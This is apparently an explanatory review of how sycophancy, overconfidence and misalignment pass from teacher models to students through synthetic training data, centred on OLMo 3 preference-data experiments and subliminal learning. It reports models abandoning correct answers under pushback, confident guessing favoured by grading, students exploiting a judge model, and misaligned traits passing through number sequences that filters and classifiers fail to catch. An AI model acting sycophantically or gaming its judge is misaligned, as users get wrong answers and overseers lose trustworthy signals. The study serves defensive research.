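# How sycophancy and miscalibration pass from generator models to the models trained on their outputs

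## Generator models, students and the two traits

Developers first train a language model to continue text from a very large collection of documents (pretraining). They then make it an assistant through a shorter period of training on examples and feedback (post-training). Much of the post-training data now comes from other language models. The model that produces the data is called the generator, or teacher, and the model trained on it is called the student.

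Developers usually choose a generator model for a skill, such as mathematics or code, but a student model trained on its outputs may also acquire its behavioural tendencies. This is called trait inheritance. Two such tendencies are sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user or flattery, and miscalibration, which is a mismatch between how sure a model sounds and how often it is right. The questions in any documented case are whether the student acquired the fault, how it did so, and whether the usual tests would have detected it.

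### How one model's outputs train another

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the student learns to reproduce given responses one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the practice in detail. The developers assembled about 2.27 million examples for the smaller of two reasoning models. Alibaba's QwQ-32B wrote many of the answers in mathematics, code and instruction following, and DeepSeek R1 wrote those for chat and safety. The team then deleted responses that were incomplete or repetitive, failed correctness checks, or mentioned other model developers. They also deleted reasoning that reflected Chinese political values, which suggests that they expected a student to pick up a generator's leanings. The report lists no filter for flattery or overstated confidence.

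According to *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), recent distillation of language models, meaning the training of a student on a teacher's outputs, mostly uses text that the teacher wrote. In a conversational example from NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the developers sampled several replies to each prompt from the model GLM-5 and kept the one that a second model rated best. To get longer conversations, they also had a language model play the user, with instructions that included challenging the assistant's assumptions. The student therefore learns to imitate GLM-5's responses to challenges, where sycophancy would show.

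A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt. Training favours the "chosen" response and disfavours the "rejected" one, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. The Olmo developers took chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, a model of the same family about fifty times smaller. They reasoned that the contrast between the two responses matters more than the quality of either, an idea known as delta learning. Further fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's responses alone had made their model worse, but the same responses became useful when paired with weaker ones. However, the two generators may differ in more than skill, and any other consistent difference becomes part of the contrast. Pairs can also come from a wider pool of models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive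 Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a second set of Olmo pairs, for which GPT-4.1 selected the chosen and rejected responses from the outputs of 23 open models.

In reinforcement learning, the student writes complete responses, called rollouts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A program can check a sum or run code, but for open-ended replies developers often use a judge model, a language model that scores or labels other models' outputs. NVIDIA's judge reads two candidate replies and scores each, and those scores served as the reward in chat training. The team noticed that larger students increasingly exploited weaknesses in the judge, so it built a bigger one. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model under training judges its own responses on tasks that no program can check, guided by only a small set of human annotations. Any bias toward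 agreement in its judging and in its replies would then sit in the same network, with little outside feedback to correct it.

On-policy distillation needs no text from the teacher. The student writes the response, and the teacher supplies the probability that it would have given to each token. NVIDIA's training signal for a token is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).

Suppose a student answers a question about an obscure date with a guess, and gave the first token of that guess a probability of 0.6. A teacher that tends to admit ignorance in such places might give it 0.2. The signal is then ln(0.2/0.6), about −1.1, and training makes the guess less likely. DeepSeek compares the two models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary at each position, and does so for more than ten specialised teachers. The quantity it minimises is

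Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(student ‖ teacherᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight of teacher i and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities depart from that teacher's. The method has spread quickly: *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 as further models that draw on several domain teachers.

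NVIDIA deliberately passed on one habit, abstaining when uncertain, from a teacher model to a student. On a benchmark score for not inventing answers, the student rose from 46.3 before distillation to 78.7 after two rounds. The teacher scored 87.0, so the student closed about four fifths of the gap. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it closed only 17 per cent of the gap to a different teacher. The developers think the method works best when the student can already write the responses the teacher prefers, and they give abstention as an example. If they are right, sycophancy and bluffing should transfer at least as well, since neither requires new knowledge. However, both teachers started as copies of the student, so these results are weak evidence about transfer between unrelated models.

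### Sycophancy and its forms

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, an assistant answers Canberra, and the user objects that it is surely Sydney. If the assistant replies, "You're right, my mistake, it's Sydney", it gives up a correct answer because the user objected, which is sycophantic agreement. If it replies, "What a sharp question, you obviously know your geography, but the capital is Canberra", it keeps the correct answer but flatters the user, which is sycophantic praise.

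Many researchers have treated sycophantic agreement and praise as symptoms of one eagerness to please. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption inside several models in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. They used sums and simple facts that the model demonstrably knew, and varied separately whether the user's claim was true and whether the reply contained praise. For each behaviour, they averaged the model's internal activations over replies that showed it and subtracted the average over replies that did not. This gave a direction in activation space. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic agreement and genuine agreement (assent to a true claim) almost coincide in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but the similarity falls to about 0.07 by layer 25. The praise direction stays nearly at right angles to both throughout.

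Separate directions might still have the same effect on behaviour, so the researchers also added each one to the activations while the model ran, a technique called steering. Steering Qwen3-30B towards sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, and no other behaviour by more than about one point. The effects were less separate in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering praise changed its rate by 38.8 points and that of one form of agreement by 7.9. The evidence is also stronger for agreement than for praise, because the natural benchmarks available to Vennemeyer and colleagues contain hardly any flattery.

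A student might inherit one form but not the other, so a test for only one form could miss what it inherited. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) likewise criticizes single sycophancy scores, because two models with equal scores may fail for different reasons and need different remedies. Praise also takes different forms. In *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a follow-up from Vennemeyer's group, most of the excess praise exaggerated the quality of what the user had produced.

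Agreement is the easier form of sycophancy to measure, because the model's answers can be checked against the facts. Blank and colleagues ask each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it initially answers correctly, then challenge the answer in 11 wordings of varying force. The sycophantic agreement rate is the percentage of these exchanges in which the model switches to a wrong answer.

### Calibration and how to measure it

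A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other figure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies this comparison to language models. A model's confidence can mean the probability it assigns internally to its answer or the figure it states in words. The two can differ, and a reader sees only the stated figure.

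The simplest measure of miscalibration is the overconfidence gap, which is mean stated confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points. If a model gives ten answers at 90 per cent confidence and six are right, its accuracy is 60 per cent and the gap is 30 points.

An average can hide errors that cancel. Add ten more answers, each stated at 50 per cent, of which eight are right. Over all twenty the mean confidence is 70 per cent and so is the accuracy, and the gap is zero, although the model is far too sure of one half and far too unsure of the other. Expected calibration error (ECE) catches this. One sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

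ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

In the example, both bins are off by 30 points, so the ECE is 30. The overconfidence gap keeps the sign of the error and ECE discards it, so a study of overconfidence needs the gap and usually reports both. A model can score perfectly on both measures without helping its user tell good answers from bad, for example if it is right 60 per cent of the time and attaches "60 per cent" to every answer.

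### Where a generator gets these faults

Sycophancy often grows during preference training, the stage in which developers fit a reward model to people's choices between responses and then train the language model to score well on it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out why. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In the idealised case, training reweights the responses that the starting model would have given:

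new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward),

where β stands for how hard the training pushes. Imagine a prompt that contains a false belief, to which the starting model assents 20 per cent of the time, and a reward model that gives every assenting response one point more than every correcting one. At β = 1 the odds of assent rise by a factor of e, about 2.7, and the rate goes from 20 to about 40 per cent. At β = 2 it reaches 65. With the one-point advantage on the side of correction, the rate would drop to about 8 per cent at β = 1. A model that never assents to begin with has nothing for the training to amplify.

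The direction of the change therefore depends on which kind of response the reward favours. When training is gentle, the change is towards the kind with the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in average reward to the human comparisons. Only pairs that compare an assenting response with a correcting one can produce it, and it depends on the average log-odds with which people prefer the assenting response. Assent can win most of these pairs and still have the lower average reward, because a few overwhelming losses can outweigh many narrow wins. People may favour assent because it feels supportive or because they share the user's mistake.

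To see how common the problem is, the researchers took a set of prompts that each contained a wrong suggestion. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses agreeing with the suggestion and 64 correcting it, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The researchers then drew several responses from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. With more draws, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. The theory assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation, which no real training run has, but the experiment did not depend on either.

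Shapira and colleagues think their result gives some support to using feedback from written rules or from other models, which would bypass the biases of human raters. Feedback from a model does this only if the model is free of the same bias. A judge model that has gone through preference training may well score agreement with the user higher, as the reward models in their experiment did on about a third of prompts.

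Overconfidence has a different origin. A pretrained model tends to be fairly well calibrated, because the pretraining objective penalises it for assigning probabilities that do not match the frequencies in its text. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. They attribute the confident guessing that survives post-training to the way the field grades its models. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average and abstaining is worth zero, so guessing always has the higher expected score. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded in this way and the tenth gave partial credit for abstaining.

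Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With t = 0.9 the deduction is nine points, and an answer that is right with probability p earns p − 9(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p exceeds 0.9. They argue from incentives and did not train models under the two schemes to compare them, so it is unclear how much of a given model's overconfidence comes from grading without this deduction. A model can also guess without overstating its confidence, by adding that it is only 10 per cent sure, but grading based on the answer alone does not reward it for saying so.

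### Inheritance and model collapse

*Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026), a study of when a teacher's data help a student, warns that a student trained with its method may still inherit the teacher's biases or hallucinations. This risk is easily confused with model collapse, a better-known danger of training on synthetic text. In model collapse, quality and diversity decline over repeated rounds as each model learns from the previous model's output. Common patterns take up more and more of the text and rare ones disappear. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe the limiting case, a closed loop with no human text, where all the probability ends up on a single output.

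Xie and Hu contrast collapse with subliminal learning, in which a trait passes through data unrelated to it in meaning. Collapse always makes a model worse and builds up over many rounds, whereas an inherited trait can pass in one round and may be harmless or even useful, as NVIDIA's abstention habit was. Xie and Hu add that in subliminal learning someone has given the teacher its trait from outside. This fits the laboratory experiments better than commercial practice, where a generator can acquire sycophancy or overconfidence from its ordinary training.

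The warning signs also differ. Xie and Hu recommend watching for a fall in the variety of word sequences, a rise in the probability of the most frequent tokens, and early losses on rare facts. A student that has learned to abandon correct answers under pressure may show none of these signs, and its benchmark scores may have risen.

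## Sycophancy passed on by preference data in OLMo 3

OLMo 3 is useful for studying trait inheritance because the Allen Institute released the training data and the model's weights from every stage of post-training. Outsiders can find the stage at which a behaviour appears and rerun that stage with different data. Blank and colleagues did both with the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, the chat version that answers without a long chain of reasoning. Its post-training consists of supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning, in that order. After supervised fine-tuning, the model gave up a correct answer under pushback in 12 per cent of exchanges. The rate rose to 32 per cent after DPO, and reinforcement learning barely changed it.

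### Pairs built for contrast

The DPO stage uses about 260,000 preference pairs. Roughly 125,000 are the delta-learning pairs, in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. About as many are GPT-judged pairs, which GPT-4.1 selected from the larger pool of models' responses. The remaining 10,000 are multi-turn conversations whose chosen and rejected versions differ only in the last reply.

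The idea behind the first group comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). Geng and colleagues applied DPO to an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, using only responses from small models. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen responses, the student's average score was 0.4 points higher than that of the official Tülu 3 model, which was trained on much better chosen responses. When a small Llama model wrote the chosen responses, the student gained 5.5 points on a set of school mathematics problems, although it was already better at them than the Llama model. A student can therefore move beyond both of its teachers in the direction in which they differ.

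The OLMo developers reached the same conclusion after their first attempt failed. According to *Olmo 3*, they updated an older set of GPT-judged pairs by using better models to write the responses, but this did not improve the results. They suspected that the chosen and rejected responses had become too similar, so they included answers from weak models for every prompt and used the worst answer as the rejected one. This raised a development model's average score on nine benchmarks from 55.4 to 57.4. Delta-learning pairs alone gave 57.6, and the two kinds together gave 60.4.

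The developers also noticed an unwanted difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses. Larger models write longer answers, so a student trained on these pairs becomes wordy. In a fifth of the delta-learning pairs, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. The developers removed chat and multi-turn pairs whose responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens. Length is easy to measure, but it is much harder to tell which of the two models would back down if a user objected when the pair contains no objections.

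### The test

Blank and colleagues took their questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They gave all 14,042 test questions to each of the 49 models in the study and drew 1,000 from the 1,032 that every model answered correctly. Every model therefore faces the same questions, and a changed answer is always a change from right to wrong. The drawback is that the questions are easy, since even models with a billion parameters or fewer had to get them right.

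Some of the 11 objections are mild ("Are you sure?"), some appeal to authority ("I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong"), and some are blunt ("That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake"). None includes a reason or a different answer.

The 11 wordings behind the average gave widely different results. Under one, the DPO model changed its answer 92 per cent of the time, up from 65 per cent before DPO. Under another, the model never changed its answer, before or after DPO. This second result serves as a control, showing that the model does not drop its answer merely because the conversation has continued.

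### Reversing the labels

To find out which pairs were responsible, the researchers trained the fine-tuned model on each main group separately. The GPT-judged pairs raised its sycophancy rate from 12 to 21 per cent, less than half the rise from the full mixture. The delta-learning pairs raised it to 35 per cent (38 in the paper's detailed table), above the released DPO model's rate.

They then swapped the labels on the delta-learning pairs, so that training favoured the responses of Qwen3-0.6B. The prompts and responses stayed the same. This student gave up a correct answer in only 0.6 per cent of exchanges, about 12 percentage points less than before DPO. However, its accuracy on the full MMLU test fell to 39 per cent, against 58 per cent for the student trained with the original labels, partly because it had picked up a long-winded style from Qwen3-0.6B and often ran out of space before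 naming an option. If the student had merely become erratic, it would have changed its answers more often, but it almost never changed them.

Simple imitation of Qwen3-32B cannot explain the original rise. On the same test, Qwen3-32B gives up a correct answer in 13.6 per cent of exchanges, hardly more than the student did before DPO. After DPO, the student does so almost three times as often as Qwen3-32B, whose responses it was trained to prefer. Qwen3-0.6B does so in only 0.6 per cent of exchanges, and the student seems to have learned from the large difference between the two teachers.

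### Why the student learns the difference

This is what one would expect from the mathematics of preference training. Suppose that teacher C writes every chosen response and teacher R every rejected one. Given two texts a and b, one from each teacher, the odds that C wrote a and R wrote b are

[p_C(a) · p_R(b)] / [p_C(b) · p_R(a)],

where p_C(a) is the probability that C would produce text a. The logarithm of these odds is

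ln(p_C(a)/p_R(a)) − ln(p_C(b)/p_R(b)).

Preference methods assume that each response has a reward, and that the log-odds of a being the chosen one equal the reward of a minus the reward of b. The two expressions match if the reward of a response y is

r(y) = ln(p_C(y)/p_R(y)).

This is the reward that best explains the labels. It is high when C is much more likely than R to write the response, for whatever reason, and it has no separate term for quality.

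DPO treats the student itself as the reward model, with the implicit reward

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where π is the student, π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before training, and β sets how closely the student must stay to that copy. (A larger β here means a smaller change, the opposite of its meaning in the formula from Shapira and colleagues.) Setting the two rewards equal gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · (p_C(y)/p_R(y))^(1/β).

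With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, DPO would thus multiply the student's old probability for each response by a power of the ratio between the two teachers' probabilities for it. Responses that both teachers are equally likely to write would keep their old probabilities relative to one another, however good or bad they are. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses pulls the student towards p_C and doesn't depend on R.

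To predict sycophancy, Blank and colleagues replace p_C(y)/p_R(y) with s_C/s_R, the ratio of the two teachers' sycophantic agreement rates. They measured a rate 22.5 times as high for Qwen3-32B as for Qwen3-0.6B, which gives a log ratio of ln 22.5 ≈ 3.1. The log ratio would be 0 for two equally sycophantic teachers, and it is −3.1 with the Qwen labels reversed.

The replacement is a rough approximation. The first ratio compares the probabilities of a particular text, such as an answer to a coding question, while the second compares how often two models back down in a quiz that is not in the training data. The derivation does not guarantee that a tendency to back down affects answers about code, or that a student would learn the tendency from those answers. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the log-ratio works as a predictor.

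### Fifteen pairs of teachers

The researchers had nine models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families write new responses to the delta-learning prompts, and trained students on 15 pairings of these teachers. The two teachers in each pair came from the same family, to limit other differences between them. The log-ratio accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the students' sycophancy (R² = 0.76). The table shows eight of the pairings. The student's sycophancy rate before DPO was 12.5 per cent.

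| Chosen teacher (its rate, %) | Rejected teacher (its rate, %) | ln(s_C/s_R) | Student after DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6) | 3.1 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-32B (13.6) | Qwen3-4B (6.7) | 0.7 | 29.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (44.9) | Llama-3.2-1B (24.2) | 0.6 | 22.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1) | 0.5 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3) | Qwen3-4B (6.7) | −0.2 | 24.5 |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4) | −0.5 | 11.9 |
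| Llama-3.2-1B (24.2) | Llama-3.1-8B (44.9) | −0.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6) | Qwen3-32B (13.6) | −3.1 | 0.6 |

A straight line through the published rates rises by about six points for each unit of the log-ratio. So compared with an evenly matched pair, a chosen teacher twice as sycophantic as its partner would add roughly four points to the student's rate, and one 22.5 times as sycophantic would add about 20. The teachers' absolute rates matter much less. OLMo-2-7B is the most sycophantic of the nine, at 46 per cent, but when it was the chosen teacher, the student's rate was only 18 per cent, because the other teacher was fairly sycophantic too.

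The table also suggests another explanation. The larger model is more sycophantic in most of these families, so students may become more sycophantic whenever they learn to prefer a larger model's answers, for some reason unrelated to the teachers' own sycophancy. Two sets of teachers can distinguish these explanations, but their results conflict. In OLMo 2, the smaller model is more sycophantic, and the student became more sycophantic when that model's answers were the chosen ones, as the log-ratio predicts. Qwen3-14B is very slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, yet choosing its answers doubled the student's sycophancy rate and choosing Qwen3-4B's roughly halved it, both the opposite of what the log-ratio predicts. The log-ratio is a good predictor overall, but something else associated with a teacher's size or skill probably contributes.

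The predictor also works for data from many teachers. For the GPT-judged pairs, the researchers averaged the sycophancy rates of the models that wrote the chosen responses, weighting each model by how many it wrote, and did the same for the rejected responses. The student trained on these pairs fell close to the same line. They suggest that the student became more sycophantic because the judge tends to choose answers from larger models, which are often also the ones that back down. But because many models contributed, no single very sycophantic teacher dominates the chosen responses.

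### A second pipeline and other training objectives

Tülu 3 is an earlier open pipeline from the Allen Institute, built on Meta's Llama 3.1. The responses in its official DPO data came from a pool of models that included the student itself, and GPT judged all of them. DPO on these data lowered sycophancy slightly, from 11 to 7 per cent. When Blank and colleagues kept the Tülu prompts but had Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B write the responses, DPO from the same starting checkpoint raised sycophancy to 27 per cent. With the OLMo 3 preference data, sycophancy rose to 29 per cent. These comparisons are stronger evidence than the OLMo result alone because they show that DPO does not always raise sycophancy and that the prompts did not cause the increase.

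DPO's particular formula does not explain the sycophancy either. The researchers also trained students with six other objectives that push a model towards some responses and away from others: KTO, IPO, ORPO, SimPO and two versions of APO. These students scored between 32 and 45 per cent, at or above the released DPO model. The highest figure is doubtful because it comes from a student, trained with one version of APO, that named no option in almost half of its second answers. The other five students did not have this problem to the same degree.

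Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses raised sycophancy from 12 to 21 per cent, less than half of DPO's increase, although it used a learning rate five times as high. This fits the derivation, in which only a contrastive method learns from what the rejected teacher does. Imitation is still not entirely safe, because a rise of this size would worry a developer who saw it on its own.

### Data that look neutral

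The sycophancy is not apparent from reading the preference pairs. An exchange like those in the test needs at least two turns, and only 4 per cent of the OLMo 3 preference data have more than one. Blank and colleagues searched these 10,000 conversations for phrases of complaint or correction and found 257 candidates, from which a language model picked out 11 that concerned facts. In those 11, the user typically asks for a fact that the assistant had missed. Both the chosen and the rejected reply comply, and the chosen one is simply better written.

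The student could also have learned more generally that agreeing with users is good. Shapira and colleagues described this route, in which the labels favour agreement and training amplifies it. To check for it, Blank and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 read every pair without knowing which response was chosen. It judged whether the user had expressed a view, whether that view was true, and how far each response endorsed it. About 6 per cent of responses showed agreement, with a slightly higher rate among rejected responses than chosen ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed the user's belief, that response was the chosen one 10.6 per cent of the time if the belief was false and 87.3 per cent of the time if it was true.

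The student became more willing to abandon a correct answer, even though these data favour correcting users who are wrong and agreeing with users who are right, which, on its face, should make a model less sycophantic. Qwen3-32B is evidently better than its small partner at spotting a false premise but worse at standing by its answer when someone objects.

### Attempts to remove the signal

A few thousand subtly bad pairs might still have escaped the judge. To find them, the researchers scored each pair by comparing it with the change in the model's internal activations during DPO. In earlier work, deleting the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63 per cent. Here, deleting up to 60,000 pairs hardly changed sycophancy.

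They also tried the reverse, picking out the pairs that ought to be the most sycophantic and training on those alone. The technique, logit-linear selection, begins with a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) that produces the behaviour. The one they settled on told the model that it yields to social pressure and changes its answer when someone disputes it. It raised the rate of changed answers from 22.6 to 38.6 per cent on a separate set of questions. (A prompt that called the model "extremely sycophantic" raised it by less than one point, so the choice of wording was not trivial.) For each response y to a prompt x, one then computes how much the system prompt s raises its log-probability:

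Δ(y) = ln π(y | x, s) − ln π(y | x).

A pair scores highly if this shift is larger for the chosen response than for the rejected one, after adjusting for length. Training on such a pair should push the student in the same direction as the system prompt does.

With the method's recommended settings, students trained on the top 25,000 delta-learning pairs were less than 3 points more sycophantic than students trained on 25,000 random pairs. With the settings used for OLMo 3, there was no difference. Deleting the top 25,000 pairs from the training data did not reduce sycophancy. But the same procedure made the student clearly more sycophantic when applied to Tülu 2.5, an older collection of preference data, so the technique works. It seems to have failed on the delta-learning pairs because the signal is spread fairly evenly across them.

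Training on random samples of different sizes supports the same conclusion. The student's sycophancy rose from 14 per cent with 10,000 delta-learning pairs to 18 per cent with 20,000, 27 per cent with 50,000 and 31 per cent with 75,000. This rise closely matched the improvement in the student's ability to tell chosen from rejected responses. A developer could therefore keep only 75,000 random delta-learning pairs, less than 30 per cent of the whole preference set, and still get a model about as sycophantic as the released DPO model.

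These figures also help explain why the first filter failed. Even if all 60,000 pairs it deleted had been delta-learning pairs, about 65,000 would have remained, enough to produce a rate of about 30 per cent. A filter can succeed only if the pairs it finds affect the rate more than the average pair does, and these apparently did not.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), an independent group at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, have since reproduced the main observations in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. Their judge model labelled fewer than 1 per cent of the responses as sycophantic, and more of these were rejected responses than chosen ones. When they used a better internal measure of sycophancy than the original one, deleting 30,000 pairs did reduce sycophancy by a statistically significant amount, but the reduction was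 small. The words in the data that activated their measure most strongly looked no different from those that activated a random measure.

### Changing the training instead of the data

Fel and colleagues then left the data alone and changed what the model could learn from them. They started from the fine-tuned model and found the direction in its activations that separates sycophantic replies from others. During DPO, they estimated for each pair how much the student's preference for the chosen response depended on that direction, and added a penalty:

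loss = DPO loss + λ · (average squared dependence on the direction).

The student may still represent sycophancy internally, but training penalizes it for using sycophancy to distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones. With this penalty, the student kept nearly all of DPO's gains on six benchmarks, while its sycophancy stayed at its pre-DPO level. The penalty worked in the 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B, with λ between 0.1 and 1.

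Filtering, penalties on individual responses and a technique based on special training prompts did no better than lowering the learning rate. They reduced sycophancy only by making the student learn less of everything. Fel and colleagues suspect that these methods need visible examples of the behaviour to act on, and here there were hardly any. Their own penalty works only if someone knows before training begins that sycophancy is the problem and can produce examples of it, so it offers no protection against a trait that nobody has thought to look for.

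### How the wording of the pushback changes the result

All of these results depend on pushback that does not name an alternative answer. Blank and colleagues also tried six wordings that name a wrong answer, such as asking whether the answer isn't really option B. With these wordings, the OLMo 3 model gave way 97.5 per cent of the time before DPO and 96.7 per cent after it. A developer who tested only with such wordings would have found the model extremely sycophantic but seen no effect from the preference data.

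The researchers consider this harmless to their argument, because the ranking of the models stays mostly the same and their claims concern differences between models. But some important differences do change. When the user names a wrong option, Qwen3-0.6B gives way in 59 per cent of cases and Qwen3-32B in 54, so Qwen3-0.6B, which had seemed almost never to give way, is now the more sycophantic teacher. The Tülu student trained on their responses, whose rate had more than doubled on the main test, fell from 71 to 60 per cent on this one. That fits the theory, since the log-ratio of the teachers is now slightly negative. The result for the OLMo student with reversed labels fits less well, because its rate also fell, from 97.5 to 82 per cent, when such evenly matched teachers should have changed it little. The student seems to inherit a particular way of responding to an unexplained objection,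 and one should be careful about calling it sycophancy in general.

Another test suggests that OLMo 3 became sycophantic at a different stage of training. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 models through 741 saved versions, from early pretraining to release. They presented a short moral story, wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves ("wrong" or "acceptable"), and then had the user disagree. To isolate the effect of pressure, they took the rate at which the model changed its verdict after disagreement and subtracted the rate after a neutral remark. In OLMo 3 7B, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points late in pretraining, when the developers introduced data containing instructions. Post-training of the Instruct version then reduced it slightly.

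The two results need not conflict, because the tests measure different things. Huang and Cai's test allows only two verdicts, so a user who states an opposing opinion always names the alternative. Blank and colleagues found that the model was already close to its ceiling under this kind of pressure before DPO. Huang and Cai also planted verdicts regardless of whether they were right, so some of the changes they counted were corrections. On a second set of items, consisting of true and false factual claims, the effect of pressure in the Instruct model did rise, from 26 points at the end of pretraining to 49 at release in the normal chat format. That comparison covers all of post-training, so it cannot isolate the effect of DPO.

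Their other main result does point to the preference stage. They measured how well an earlier version of a model predicts which items the released model will give way on under pressure, beyond what its answers without pressure already predict. For OLMo 3 7B Instruct, the version from before DPO removed 53 per cent of the remaining prediction error, and the version from after DPO removed 92 per cent. Even where preference training did not make the model more likely to give way on average, it largely determined which items the model gave way on.

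### Choosing teachers, and the limits of the evidence

Blank and colleagues recommend that developers pair teachers of similar sycophancy. They suggest that the realistic way to do this is to have a judge select responses from a large pool of models. Using a judge only partly works, because the GPT-judged half of the OLMo 3 data still raised sycophancy from 12 to 21 per cent. Relying only on judged pairs would also mean leaving out the delta-learning pairs, which lowered the benchmark average from 60.4 to 57.4 in the development runs reported in *Olmo 3*.

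Deliberately matching the teachers looks more promising. With OLMo-2-32B as the chosen teacher and OLMo-2-7B as the rejected one, the student's sycophancy did not change, and its MMLU accuracy rose by about a point, much as it did with the original teachers. But a developer would have to measure the teachers in several ways, because Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B would have looked well matched on the test with a wrong option in the prompt alone.

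The evidence has several limits. Blank and colleagues trained only students of 7 or 8 billion parameters, because few developers release the checkpoints and data that such experiments need. Fel and colleagues show that the problem and a remedy extend to 32 billion parameters, but only within the OLMo family. The error margins in the original study reflect variation between questions, not between repeated training runs. Both pipelines come from the same institute. All of the evidence concerns one kind of sycophancy on multiple-choice questions, so it is unknown whether flattery, or agreement with a user's opinions on open questions, passes through preference pairs in the same way.

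The teachers were Qwen3 models from Alibaba, and the students started from OLMo 3 and Llama 3.1, which were pretrained separately from Qwen3. This trait inheritance therefore does not depend on the teacher and student sharing a starting model, whereas some other forms seem to.

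## Traits passed on through number sequences

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data that have nothing to do with that trait. This seems to depend largely on the generator and the trained model sharing the same starting model. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues) reported the effect in July 2025, and *Nature* published the study in April 2026.

### The owl experiment

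The researchers used a system prompt to tell a model, the teacher, that it loved owls. They asked the teacher to continue short lists of numbers, and it gave answers such as "285, 574, 384". They discarded every answer that broke a strict format, so no words remained. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the prompts and remaining answers, without the system prompt. Finally, they asked the student to name its favourite animal, wording the question in many different ways.

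A GPT-4.1 student trained on number sequences from a GPT-4.1 teacher named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, according to the publisher's summary, Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The rate was 12 per cent for a control student trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, so training on numbers is not enough to produce the preference.

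The trait also passed when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning for mathematics problems. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) has since added eight more kinds of task, and animal preferences passed in all of them.

In a more worrying version of the experiment, Cloud and colleagues used a misaligned teacher, which gave harmful answers after fine-tuning on insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teacher's number sequences. When the teacher produced reasoning instead, they kept only solutions that were correct and showed no sign of misalignment. Students trained on either kind of data still became misaligned, while those trained on the reasoning of aligned teachers did not.

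The researchers checked whether the filters might have missed some hint of the trait. They read many examples, asked language models to classify the data, and placed examples in a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait. None of these methods reliably detected it.

The best evidence against a hidden hint in the numbers is that their effect depends on the student model. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed the preference to GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. If the numbers had encoded owls in a way that models in general could read, Qwen2.5 should have learned the preference too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, and Cloud and colleagues think this is because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

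### Why imitation pulls the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a teacher and student share their initial weights, one sufficiently small step of training the student to imitate the teacher cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are.

The reasoning is short when the student minimises squared error. Let θ₀ be the shared weights, and suppose that the teacher acquired its trait through one small step of gradient descent on a loss L, which might be low for a model that prefers owls:

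θ_T = θ₀ + εd, where d = −∇L(θ₀).

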